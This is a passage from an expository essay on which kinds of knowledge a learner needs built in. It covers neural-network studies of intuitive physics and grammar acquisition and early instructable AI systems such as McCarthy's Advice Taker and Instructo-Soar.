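In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, directly tested V-JEPA for object permanence and other physical knowledge. V-JEPA is a pair of neural networks that learns by filling in missing parts of videos. One network, the encoder, turns video into an internal representation, and the other predicts the representation of the part the researchers have hidden. Predicting representations instead of pixels lets V-JEPA ignore unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves. The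 designers built in this form of prediction but no concept of an object.

The test copies the looking-time method. The researchers show V-JEPA two videos that are identical except that something impossible happens in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. At each moment the model predicts what will come next, and the researchers measure how far the prediction is from what the video shows. They count a pair as correct if this "surprise" is greater for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

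V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. On IntPhys, it did at least as well as people on every property tested. A smaller version, trained only on instructional videos, scored 86% on object permanence in IntPhys, compared with 51% for untrained networks. Training repeatedly on just 128 hours of unique video was enough for scores above 70% on every IntPhys property. Networks that predicted pixels did little better than untrained ones.

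Garrido and colleagues conclude that a machine does not need hardwired core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. They seem to be right about object permanence in simple scenes like those of IntPhys. But V-JEPA did not reliably outperform untrained networks on collisions or on solidity, the principle that one object cannot pass through another. A baby has to expect both permanence and solidity to find the drawbridge surprising. V-JEPA also works with clips of only three or four seconds, whereas the chicks remembered an object's location for at least a minute.

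The success also did not carry over to IntPhys2, a harder test with moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural ways of hiding objects. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of head-camera video from the same child and two others. That model scored 50% on IntPhys2, the same as guessing. A version trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%, while people scored 96%.

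More video of the same kind therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem for this type of network, but the failure doesn't show that a designer must build in a concept of objects. Su and colleagues point out that children also move, touch things and see the results, none of which was in the training data. They also found that the surprise scores for possible and impossible videos followed almost the same pattern, so a little noise could change which was higher. Like looking time, surprise is an indirect measure, and a poor score may partly reflect the measurement.

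To argue that a built-in concept of objects is necessary, an experimenter would need to train two otherwise identical learners, one with the concept and one without, and keep increasing the data for both. If the learner without the concept stopped improving while it still performed poorly, whichever learning rule it used, that would be much better evidence, though still not proof.

### Easy questions for current models

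Today's language models learn mostly from text and images made by people. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 models that accept both text and images. Their 1,503 questions covered 12 abilities, ranging from those that develop in infancy to those that appear late in childhood. To test object permanence, for instance, they showed a model a ball going under one of several cups, then the cups changing places, and asked where the ball was. The table compares people with two OpenAI models from 2024.

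| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seeing where one object ends and another begins | 86% | 87% | 79% |
| Object permanence | 88% | 53% | 57% |
| Intuitive physics | 92% | 59% | 75% |
| Judging what another person can see | 92% | 43% | 55% |
| Judging what another person wants | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Using tools | 92% | 97% | 98% |

The models did worst on several abilities that children acquire early and best on those they acquire late. The larger models did better on the late abilities, but their gains were smaller on most of the early ones, and they were worse at judging what another person can see. Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack the core knowledge that supports human reasoning. Another reading is that a system can answer questions about tools and intentions without first mastering object permanence.

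Whether that reading is right depends on how the models got their answers. The researchers paired 45 questions with altered versions that looked similar but had the opposite answer. For example, one type of question involves a bridge that only appears to narrow with distance, so an altered version would need a bridge that really narrows. A model that understands the principle should get both right. Almost none did equally well on both versions, and GPT-4o was among those that tended to get the original right and the altered one wrong, which suggests that it relied on familiar patterns. However, describing the relevant concept in the prompt raised average accuracy by more than six percentage points, so some models apparently had knowledge that they did not use without that description.

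Those models are now old. The best current ones solve nearly all the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which presuppose core knowledge.

Their success is good evidence that designers don't have to write core knowledge in by hand, at least for puzzles of this kind. It doesn't show that a learner can do without such knowledge, because a model trained on people's writing and photographs picks up their division of the world into objects, places and people before any user starts teaching it.

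A wrong answer about a picture can also come from poor vision. *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions about visual skills that people develop early in life, and its results show that a model can be good at advanced reasoning without reliable basic vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses using 2,876 questions on tasks such as reading text, counting and tracking objects. The questions were checked for ambiguity so that a wrong answer would reflect a failure to see and not a misunderstanding of the task.

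A model that miscounts the cups in a picture may still be able to predict that a ball stays under its cup. Someone who wants to teach the model can check whether the problem is its vision or its understanding of hidden objects by describing the scene in words and asking the same question again. If the model now answers correctly, it needs better vision, and a lesson about hidden objects would not help.

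## Deciding whether knowledge of language must be built in

Most explicit instruction requires a learner that already understands language. For example, a teacher can describe a scene to a model only if the model understands the words. Children can already use a language when they start school, although their parents deliberately taught them little of it. Many linguists, following Chomsky, think this is possible only because part of grammar is innate.

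Experience has largely shown that a designer with plenty of text doesn't need to build in knowledge of language. Today's language models use English fluently, though nobody wrote a grammar into them. But these models typically learn from billions of words, while a child hears fewer than 100 million by the age of five. Built-in knowledge of language could still matter for a machine that must learn from as little as a child does, or learn a language with few written records.

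### The poverty of the stimulus

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the best-known argument for innate grammar in steps. Applied to English yes/no questions, it goes like this:

1. A child has to find the rule that turns "The boy will win" into "Will the boy win?"
2. At least two rules fit. One moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "will" or "can") to the front. The other moves the auxiliary of the main clause.
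3. The rules differ only on more complicated sentences, such as "The boy who can swim will win", and children rarely hear questions made from these. Nor do parents usually tell them which questions would be ungrammatical.
4. Children still end up with the main-clause rule. They say "Will the boy who can swim win?" and not "Can the boy who swim will win?"
5. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could reliably choose the right rule from this evidence.
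6. Children must therefore have a bias specific to language.

The facts in the argument are fairly solid. According to a 2002 estimate, the decisive questions make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. Yang and colleagues searched their own collection of text and found about one such sentence in 450. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children younger than about four and a half got 38% of such questions right, and older children got 80%.

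The last two steps are weaker. Every learner needs some inductive bias, including a child, but that bias might not be about language. Gold's theorem doesn't show that it must be, either. The child may also have indirect evidence. A child who often hears "he" where another speaker would say "the boy who can swim" has reason to treat those five words as a unit, and is then more likely to skip over the "can" inside it.

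### Networks with a child's supply of words

Since 2023, the yearly BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. Yang and colleagues used this approach to test the argument for innate grammar. Their benchmark, POSH-BENCH, covers four phenomena that linguists often cite as evidence for it.

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
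|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands (phrases that a question word cannot come from) | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding (whom "herself" can refer to) | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

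The benchmark divides these into nine types, with 500 pairs of sentences each. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

The researchers trained transformers, LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and updates a memory) and 5-gram models (which predict each word from the previous four). The training sets had 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The three smaller sets span estimates of what a child hears by age five, and about three-quarters of their text was transcribed speech. From these three, the researchers also removed every sentence that directly showed the right rule for one of the four phenomena. The table gives the results of training without those sentences, except at 100 million words, where they left the text unchanged.

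| | Transformer, 10M | Transformer, 30M | Transformer, 50M | Transformer, 100M | LSTM, 100M | 5-gram, 100M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 82.8% | 63.9% |
| Question formation | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 45.1% | 57.5% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 57.6% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 75.9% | 43.4% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 70.1% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 82.1% | 73.6% |
| Average | 63.6% | 63.6% | 69.0% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 59.6% |

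Trained on only 10 million words, the transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena. Yang and colleagues conclude that they learned rules about sentence structure from indirect evidence alone. That is plausible for islands and, with more text, for binding, but much less convincing for question formation, where the 5-gram model did better than the transformer at every training-set size. A model that uses only the previous four words cannot represent the structure of these sentences, so a score slightly above 50% may just reflect how common certain short strings of words are. The transformer's score also fell as its training text grew, and was no better than chance at 100 million words.

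Restoring the direct evidence at its natural frequency made no consistent difference. With 50 million words, the transformers averaged 66.9% with it and 69.0% without it. On question formation, the phenomenon that linguists cite most often, they scored 54.1% with it and 53.8% without it. The models therefore failed on question formation whether or not they had the sentences whose rarity the argument depends on, because they lacked a way to use those sentences.

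The kind of text mattered more. Transformers trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia averaged 66.1%, compared with 74.7% for those trained on the mixture of speech and simple writing. Most of the difference came from "wanna", which hardly ever appears in an encyclopedia. The Wikipedia models did better on question formation, scoring 60.4%.

Children seem to learn these things faster than transformers do. In earlier studies, children's scores on binding rose from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at about six, while the transformers reached only 73.1% after training on more words than most five-year-olds have heard. The comparison is rough, because the children produced sentences or acted them out, while the models only compared two written sentences. The models also had no access to what the sentences were about. Lack of sight can't be the whole explanation, though, since blind children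 learn language too.

A transformer can master all four phenomena given enough training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every one of the nine types.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, report a clearer case of learning from indirect evidence. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" and not "fluffy two dogs". People who learn a made-up language from phrases with one modifier each also tend to keep the adjective closer to the noun when they first combine two modifiers. The researchers split up every phrase that combined modifiers of different kinds in 100 million words of Wikipedia, so that "two fluffy dogs" might become "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs". Transformers trained on the resulting text still preferred the usual order in 70% to 76% of test phrases. They were most consistent on phrases like "these two dogs",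 whereas people are most consistent on phrases like "these fluffy dogs", so the models may have acquired the preference differently.

### Adding biases to the network

If children learn faster because of a bias, giving a network the right bias should help it learn faster too. Yang and colleagues tested three biases in small transformers trained on 10 million words of text.

The weakest bias came from training the network on strings of matching brackets before any English, to give it practice with nested structure. The strongest, which is specific to language, used a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which, and trained the network to attend more to words that are close together in that structure. The third imitated a young child's limited memory by penalizing attention to distant words. The penalty shrank by 40% with each pass through the text and had almost gone by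 the tenth.

On three broader tests of English grammar, the bias towards sentence structure helped most, followed by the memory limit. On POSH-BENCH the differences were smaller and less consistent. The structural bias helped with binding and question formation but not with islands. Scores on islands improved when the researchers combined brackets with the memory limit. A bias that improves a model's grammar in general may therefore do little for the rare constructions that the argument for innate grammar relies on. But Yang and colleagues tested only one version of each bias, and another might work better.

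### Distilling a preference for simple languages

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to transfer a bias from a Bayesian learner to a neural network. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. It can learn from very few examples but becomes impractically slow on real language. A neural network handles real language well but needs many more examples.

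Their method has three steps:

1. Write down the prior. They used one over artificial languages, each a set of strings built from a few primitives. One primitive means "one or more copies of", so applying it to AB gives the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Languages that need fewer primitives are more probable.
2. Draw languages at random from this prior.
3. For each language, train a copy of the network on some strings and test it on others. Then adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would have learned that language better.

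After 25,000 rounds, the network has starting weights from which it can learn this kind of language quickly. McCoy and Griffiths tested it on 56 artificial languages that researchers had used to test an earlier Bayesian program. The distilled network needed about as many examples as that program, and an ordinary network needed about ten times as many. The distilled network took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian program could take a week.

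The benefit mostly disappeared on English. The researchers trained both networks on 8.6 million words of parents' speech to children and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point. The distilled network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75. The bias helped more when there was less text to learn from. In a preprint of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) reported scores of 51.2 and 57.4 with one thirty-second of the text and a much smaller network. A useful bias should behave this way, because 8.6 million words can teach a network most of what the bias would have provided.

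In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that the network acquired a prior. A prior keeps influencing a Bayesian learner however long it trains on the data. The distilled network only has a good starting point, and nothing in its later training keeps it there. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued training, the network got better on the strings it had seen and worse on new ones.

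They also tested it on the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, in which a learner has to count the As to know when the Bs should stop. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network had a perfect score by the original measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. But it ended strings in the right place only up to 38 As. The Bayesian program learned the rule, which works for any number of As.

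The network did reach more than twice the length of anything in its training, so it had learned more than a list. This fits the argument Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) make in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, that the procedure gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, and not a general preference for simplicity. In some cases, practice on a single artificial language was enough. Which description is right matters for lessons that go beyond the examples, because a rough counter eventually fails where a rule does not. It may not matter to a designer who only needs the network to learn quickly.

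### Starting with brackets, music or proteins

A simpler way to supply a bias is to train the network on something else before language. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained models on strings of many types of brackets. Every bracket had to close, but pairs could cross, as in ( [ ) ]. Including the bracket training, a model with a billion weights needed 1.10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict text as well as a model trained only on text did after 1.63 billion, a saving of 33%. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

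Brackets have little to do with grammar as linguists describe it, so Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, tried something closer to Chomsky's theory. They generated sentence skeletons without words, using three operations from that theory. Merge combines two units into a larger one, Agree matches features such as singular and plural, and Move shifts a phrase and leaves a marker in its old place. A model trained on these skeletons for its first 500 steps needed 29% fewer steps overall to match one trained on text alone for 25,000 steps. In the same experiment, starting with brackets also reduced the steps by 29%, and starting with a simplified version of the skeletons reduced them by 31%, while random symbols gave no reduction.

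The skeletons did not improve the model's grammar, either. It scored 75.5% on a standard test, compared with 75.8% without them and 76.4% when it started with brackets. With skeletons, the model learned text with reversed word order, which no human language resembles, less readily than it did with brackets. The operations from linguistic theory therefore gave it a somewhat more human preference, but the full skeletons saved no more training than brackets did.

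Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, went further from language. Before training small models on English, Dutch and Chinese, they started them on one of the following:

- artificial grammars based on English sentence structure
- piano music
- cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to the states of their neighbors
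- protein sequences.

In the best cases, the model needed only about 60% of the usual number of tokens, including those from the first stage. Music and the artificial grammars helped most. Cellular automata with 16 possible states per cell also helped, but the advantage of noisier ones with 256 states disappeared later in training. Proteins gave only a small improvement, similar to that from random numbers.

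Piano music contains no nouns or verbs, so at least some of what makes language easier to learn is not specific to language. Veitsman and colleagues found that the models that benefited most from training on music or grammars were also the ones whose weights changed least during later training on text, which suggests that they were reusing what they had learned.

These starts saved training text but hardly changed scores on tests of grammar and comprehension. Starting with English Wikipedia instead raised those scores by a little over one percentage point and improved prediction far more than music did. For a designer who is short of text in one language, text in another is therefore a better first choice than music.

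### Learning what kind of thing a word names

A learner needs words as well as grammar. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a fairly generic neural network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match some common words to the right pictures, including pictures unlike those in the recordings. It had no built-in rules about what words can mean, so general learning can at least start a vocabulary.

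Children also learn general patterns in how words are used. A child who knows that balls are round and blocks are square may conclude that objects with the same name usually have the same shape. Psychologists call such a generalization about generalizations an overhypothesis. It makes later learning much more efficient, because a child who sees one "zull" can ignore its color and expect other zulls to have the same shape. In a 2002 study by Linda Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds who spent eight weeks learning names for objects grouped by shape began to apply other new names to objects of the same shape too.

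*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether small transformers do the same. The models were given sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Each noun always appeared with the same made-up word for shape, while the words for color and texture varied. The models always preferred the right shape word for nouns they had seen. For new nouns they scored 50% to 52%, where guessing would score 50%.

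That main result is less informative than it looks. A model that has never seen a zull mentioned can't know its shape, and neither could a child who fully understood that names go with shape. In a fairer follow-up experiment, the models first read one sentence that gave a zull's shape. The correct shape word then rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28 among their predictions, but it rose almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had become more likely to repeat a word they had just seen, without connecting it to the zull.

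The models struggled partly because they could barely tell new nouns apart. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers that it adjusts during training, and these models had never adjusted the lists for the new nouns. When Cacioli replaced those lists with the lists for familiar nouns, the models' internal states became distinct again. Valiant had this ability to distinguish new words in mind when he required an educable system to attach any name to a new concept. The training sentences were also so uniform that the models could do well by learning which kind of word goes in which position. The experiment shows that learning to predict the next word does not guarantee that a model will form an overhypothesis, but larger models trained on more varied text may still form one.

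### What nativists can still say

The linguist Richard Futrell and the cognitive scientist Kyle Mahowald argued in a 2025 article that linguists should take language models seriously. Their reply to 25 commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), describes several nativist objections.

Johan Bolhuis and colleagues object that language models are statistical systems that analyze strings of words, whereas human language comes from a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings can still learn to represent structure. Children learn from streams of sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sound. Researchers have to test a particular model and look inside it to find out whether it has learned the structure.

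Another objection is that language models can learn "impossible" languages, with rules that no human language has, such as rules based only on counting word positions. If models learn these as easily as English, they can't explain why human languages are the way they are. But in a 2024 study that Mahowald co-wrote, every impossible version of English tested was harder for models to learn than English. People aren't strictly limited to possible languages either, since participants in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

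Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz question whether there is a real difference between hard constraints, which rule a grammar out, and soft ones, which only make it less likely. They point out that every learner has some hard limits, because there are functions that no computer can compute. But this doesn't help explain why a network that could fit almost any pattern tends to learn some much more readily than others. Futrell and Mahowald attribute this to soft preferences, such as one for rules that relate nearby words. Such a preference could be innate in people, and even specific to language.

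They therefore claim that language models widen the range of innate biases worth considering, not that the models refute innate bias. A language learner evidently doesn't need a built-in grammar with a few switches for experience to set, and the success of large models supports them on this. That success is weaker evidence about whether soft, general biases are enough to learn a language from what a child hears. Nativists can fairly cite the transformers that were still guessing about question formation after 100 million words, but they can't yet cite a built-in grammar that closes the gap, because the one bias in that study that came from sentence structure didn't close it either.

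## Building a system that can follow explicit instruction

A learner can understand an instruction and still be unable to act on it or remember it for later. It needs an interpreter to turn the instruction into behavior. Today's language models mostly acquire this ability in training, but earlier AI researchers wrote interpreters by hand, and their designs make it easier to see what a system needs before it can learn from instruction.

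### Why reward is a slow way to teach

A machine that learns only from reward and punishment needs very little built in. Turing taught a child machine a few things this way, but he thought his teaching method was "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success.

Turing also pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He imagined that a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing at the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up "very sore indeed".

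Suppose the text has 1,000 characters, each one of 32 possible letters, spaces and punctuation marks. A yes/no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so settling one character takes five answers (2^5 = 32) and the whole text takes at least 5,000. Reaching that minimum requires clever questions, such as whether the next character comes in the first half of the alphabet. A pupil who can only guess one character at a time needs about 16,500 signals on average, of which 15,500 will be blows for wrong guesses. If the teacher signals only after the pupil has recited the whole text, there are 32^1000 texts to try.

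A pupil who already knew English would need fewer signals, because they could predict many letters from the ones before. A machine can also manage with fewer signals if it learns to predict them. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes TAMER, an early system in which a person rates an agent's actions as it works. The agent learns to predict those ratings and uses its predictions to choose what to do next. This helps when good actions resemble each other, but it would not help much with learning the exact words of a poem.

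As a remedy, Turing proposed a second, "unemotional" channel for giving the machine orders in a symbolic language. The teacher would first use rewards and punishments to train it to obey these orders, and would then use the orders for most of the teaching.

Turing's example of an order was "Do your homework now". The machine has a system of logical inference built in and stores propositions, each marked with a status such as "well established". When the teacher gives the order, the machine records as well established that the teacher said it. It already holds as well established that everything the teacher says is true. From these two propositions it infers "Do your homework now" and marks that as well established too. The machine is built to carry out any order with this status, so it starts its homework.

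Without that last step, which isn't an inference, the machine could store the order, accept it and do nothing. But the machine can be given much else as orders, including advice on how to reason. Logic permits many steps at any point, and Turing suggested telling the machine which to prefer, for example by forbidding a method once it has proved another to be quicker.

### The Advice Taker

McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which people could improve just by making statements to it. They would need to know little about how it worked or what it already knew. He had presented the idea at a symposium in November 1958, according to a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky, who planned to build the system together. (Marvin Minsky was another founder of AI.)

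McCarthy held that a program can learn something only if it can first be told it. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which could adjust how much weight it gave to features of a position and avoid moves that had lost earlier games. It could not have discovered an abstract principle of the game, because it had no simple way to represent one. A machine could in principle search through all possible programs for the right behavior, but hardly any programs do anything interesting, and a small, useful change in behavior may require a large and complicated change to the program. McCarthy compared this kind of search to making random changes to an animal's blueprints, which would usually produce a wart or parts that didn't meet.

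His argument shows that a learner needs a convenient way to represent what it is supposed to discover, but not that it must be able to accept the same thing stated in a sentence. A neural network can learn to recognize elephants from examples, even though nobody could state the rule to it.

McCarthy preferred to instruct a machine with statements of fact rather than orders. The machine can combine a new fact with the information it already has. A fact's meaning also depends less than an order's on when the teacher gives it, so the teacher can add afterthoughts. A machine can carry out a list of orders faster, though, and needs no prior knowledge to do so.

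McCarthy illustrated this with a man who is at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. Sixteen premises describe the situation, including that the car is at home, that one can walk around the home and that one can drive around the county. The program works out that the man can walk to the car and then drive to the airport. It then issues an order for the first step, to walk from the desk to the car. McCarthy expected nearly all the premises to be in the program's memory already, but in a general form. He thought it would be cheating to supply "one can drive from home to the airport", because a county with 100 known places would need 4,950 sentences like it.

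The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He pointed out that the man in its example might do better to call a taxi or cancel his flight. McCarthy replied that the example was meant for studying the reasoning, not for solving a practical problem, and he had not yet started to program the system. Bar-Hillel also asked how a machine with millions of facts would find the few that mattered. This was a good question, because each new statement gives such a system more to use but also more to search. McCarthy had only a partial answer. He would file facts under the goals they serve, and the program would look first under wanting to be at the airport, then under wanting to be somewhere, then under wanting anything at all.

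### Rules that a teacher cannot just state

The Advice Taker was meant to hold as much of its knowledge as possible as statements. The exception was a fixed routine for drawing conclusions by modus ponens, the rule that Q follows from "if P then Q" and P. Why could a teacher not supply that rule as a statement too?

Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, had shown why in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises:

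- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal some third thing.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but does not yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides of the triangle are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook. But the Tortoise still hasn't drawn the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

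The regress shows that a system will never reach a conclusion if every step requires another statement permitting it. The system must have at least one procedure that it can apply to statements without consulting a statement about how to do so. Carroll's story doesn't show which procedure this must be, or whether the learner has it from birth. It need not be a rule of logic, since a machine that looks up each order in a table and carries out the matching entry also avoids the regress.

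In Turing's computer, the fixed control carries out the instructions. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, point out that any rule that one machine follows by reading it could be built into another, as the rules of addition are built into the moving parts of a mechanical calculator. A designer therefore has a lot of choice about which rules to build in, but can't leave all of them as text.

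Some rules are harder than others to teach by stating them. Finn (2019), in *The Adoption Problem and Anti-Exceptionalism about Logic*, discusses a thought experiment by the philosophers Saul Kripke and Romina Padró. Harry has never drawn a conclusion about a particular case from a statement about all cases. He believes that all ravens are black, but can't conclude that a raven in a dark room is black. Someone tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believes this too. It doesn't help, because it is another universal statement, and applying it to ravens requires the kind of inference he can't make. Finn argues that modus ponens has the same problem, since any statement of it has the form "if this, then that".

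Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, think it rests on natural assumptions that can be resisted. Devitt and Roberts argue that Harry could accept the principle and then practice, as a high jumper starts from a description of the Fosbury flop and trains until the movements are automatic. Padró excludes training, because Harry's acceptance of the principle is supposed to be his only reason for reasoning in the new way. Devitt and Roberts answer that nobody learns any skill under that condition. Lixandru (2025), in *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem*, suggests that Harry lacks the concept ALL and could acquire it by playing a game of seeking and finding.

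Harry could probably learn in one of these ways, but each uses practice as well as a statement. A designer who leaves out this kind of inference must therefore give the learner another way to acquire it.

### From a sentence to a stored rule

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a general framework for building agents out of memories, if-then rules and a way of learning new rules. When its rules don't determine what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. When it succeeds, a mechanism called chunking forms a new rule from the facts that led to the solution, so the same impasse will not arise again.

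Huffman and Laird used Soar in the 1990s to build Instructo-Soar, which they describe in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*. It controls a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, a magnet and a light. At the start the robot can go to a table, move its arm and open or close its hand, but it doesn't know how to pick anything up. A teacher types "Pick up the red block", and the lesson goes like this:

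1. The parser finds a command with one object and matches "the red block" to a block in the room. No stored action fits the command, so the program creates a new one, with a slot for the object, and links the words "pick up" to it.
2. The program doesn't know how to perform the new action, so it asks. The teacher tells it to go to the yellow table, move its arm above the block, move down, close the hand and move up. (The arm has to be raised before it can move above the block. The program doesn't know this, so it asks about that step too.)
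3. The program carries out each step and memorizes it by rote. It can't yet work out what the steps are for, because it doesn't know what the finished action should achieve.
4. The teacher says that the action is finished. The program guesses that the goal is everything that has changed: the robot is at a table, it is holding the block, and its hand and the block are in the air. The teacher can correct this guess, for instance by saying that the robot need not be at the table.
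5. The program replays the steps in its internal model of the room to check that they lead to the goal. Chunking turns each step into a general rule that contains only the conditions the replay depended on.

From the instruction "Move to the yellow table", the robot learns roughly this rule: "if the goal is to pick up a small object, the object is on a table and the hand is open, go to that table". The rule omits color because color made no difference. It includes size because the hand can grip only small objects, although the teacher never mentioned size. The robot can now pick up a green block without another lesson. It can also start partway through the action or respond if another robot takes the block.

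This generalization depends on what the program already knows. Huffman and Laird removed its knowledge of side effects, such as the fact that closing the hand around a block means the robot is holding it. The replay then failed to reach the goal, and the program had to guess which conditions mattered. Its new rule was too general because it applied to blocks of any size, and too narrow because it applied only to blocks.

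A program can also learn more from a reason than from an order. If the teacher says "Never grasp green blocks" without explaining why, the program learns to avoid grasping green blocks. If the teacher adds that green blocks are explosive, the program learns to avoid grasping anything explosive, because it already knows that touching explosive things can be dangerous. If it is later told that blue blocks are explosive, it will avoid grasping those too.

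### What a robot needed before its first word

Instructo-Soar could see its simulated world perfectly and already knew what "red" meant. Rosie, a later Soar agent, has a real robot arm, a camera and some foam blocks, as *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents* (2016) explains. Mohan, Mininger and colleagues describe an early version in *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction*, a paper from 2012 that they posted online in 2025. That robot began without the meanings of words such as "red", "triangle", "left of" or "store", but it had a lot built in:

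- Language: an English parser with a fixed dictionary and grammar, and rules for conducting a conversation.
- Perception: software that divides the scene into objects and measures their color, size and shape, and a way to compare the positions of two objects along three axes.
- Action and planning: commands to point, pick up and put down, and models that predict what these will do.
- Memory: separate stores for the current situation, rules, facts and past events, plus chunking.

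Suppose the teacher says "Store the orange triangle." The robot asks what kind of property "orange" is, learns that it is a color, and takes the triangle as an example. It then asks for the goal of storing, and the teacher answers that the object should be in the pantry. If the robot doesn't know "in", it asks for an example of that too, keeping unfinished lessons in a stack so that it can return to them. The teacher then leads it through picking up the triangle and putting it in the pantry. The robot replays these steps much as Instructo-Soar does, and from then on "store" includes the pantry even though the command doesn't mention it.

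Mohan and colleagues measured how many examples each kind of word took.

| Kind of word | Average number of examples | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Color | 1 per color | 100% |
| Size | 1.5 per size | 100% |
| Shape | 12.9 per shape | 96% |
| Preposition | 3.17 per preposition | 94% |
| Verb | 1.26 per type of command | 100% |

These numbers are small mainly because the designers made the hypothesis space small. The robot represents an object's color by a single average, and the tests used only four colors, so one example of each was enough. Shape took longer because the robot's measurements did not separate shapes as neatly. No number of examples could have taught the robot a word for a texture or a smell. But it was flexible within its limits, and a teacher could have taught it to use "red" for a shape.

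Lessons also became shorter as the robot learned. It started 24 exchanges in response to its first command, but eventually it could carry out a command without asking anything. *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (2016) extended the approach to tasks made up of other tasks, and to simple puzzles and games.

### Requirements for interactive task learning

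Researchers call this kind of teaching interactive task learning. Huffman and Laird drew up 11 requirements for it. One concerns understanding the instruction, three concern the conversation, and seven concern learning something general from the instruction. They judged that Instructo-Soar met seven of the 11, at least partly. Mohan and colleagues concentrated on the conversation. They wanted both the teacher and the robot to be able to lead it, and the robot to use context to interpret incomplete sentences. The table compares the two systems on some of these points.

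| Requirement | Instructo-Soar | Mohan and colleagues' robot |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher can use an unknown command within a lesson | Yes | Yes |
| Either side can start a lesson | No, only the learner | Yes |
| It learns what colors and shapes look like | No, built in | Yes |
| It accepts instructions about imagined situations | Yes, in a single sentence | No |
| It copes with incorrect knowledge or instructions | No | No |

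McCarthy had asked that the system be able to improve its own methods of improvement, which neither list emphasizes. Both systems learn new actions, but not better ways of learning them.

### Where instruction breaks down

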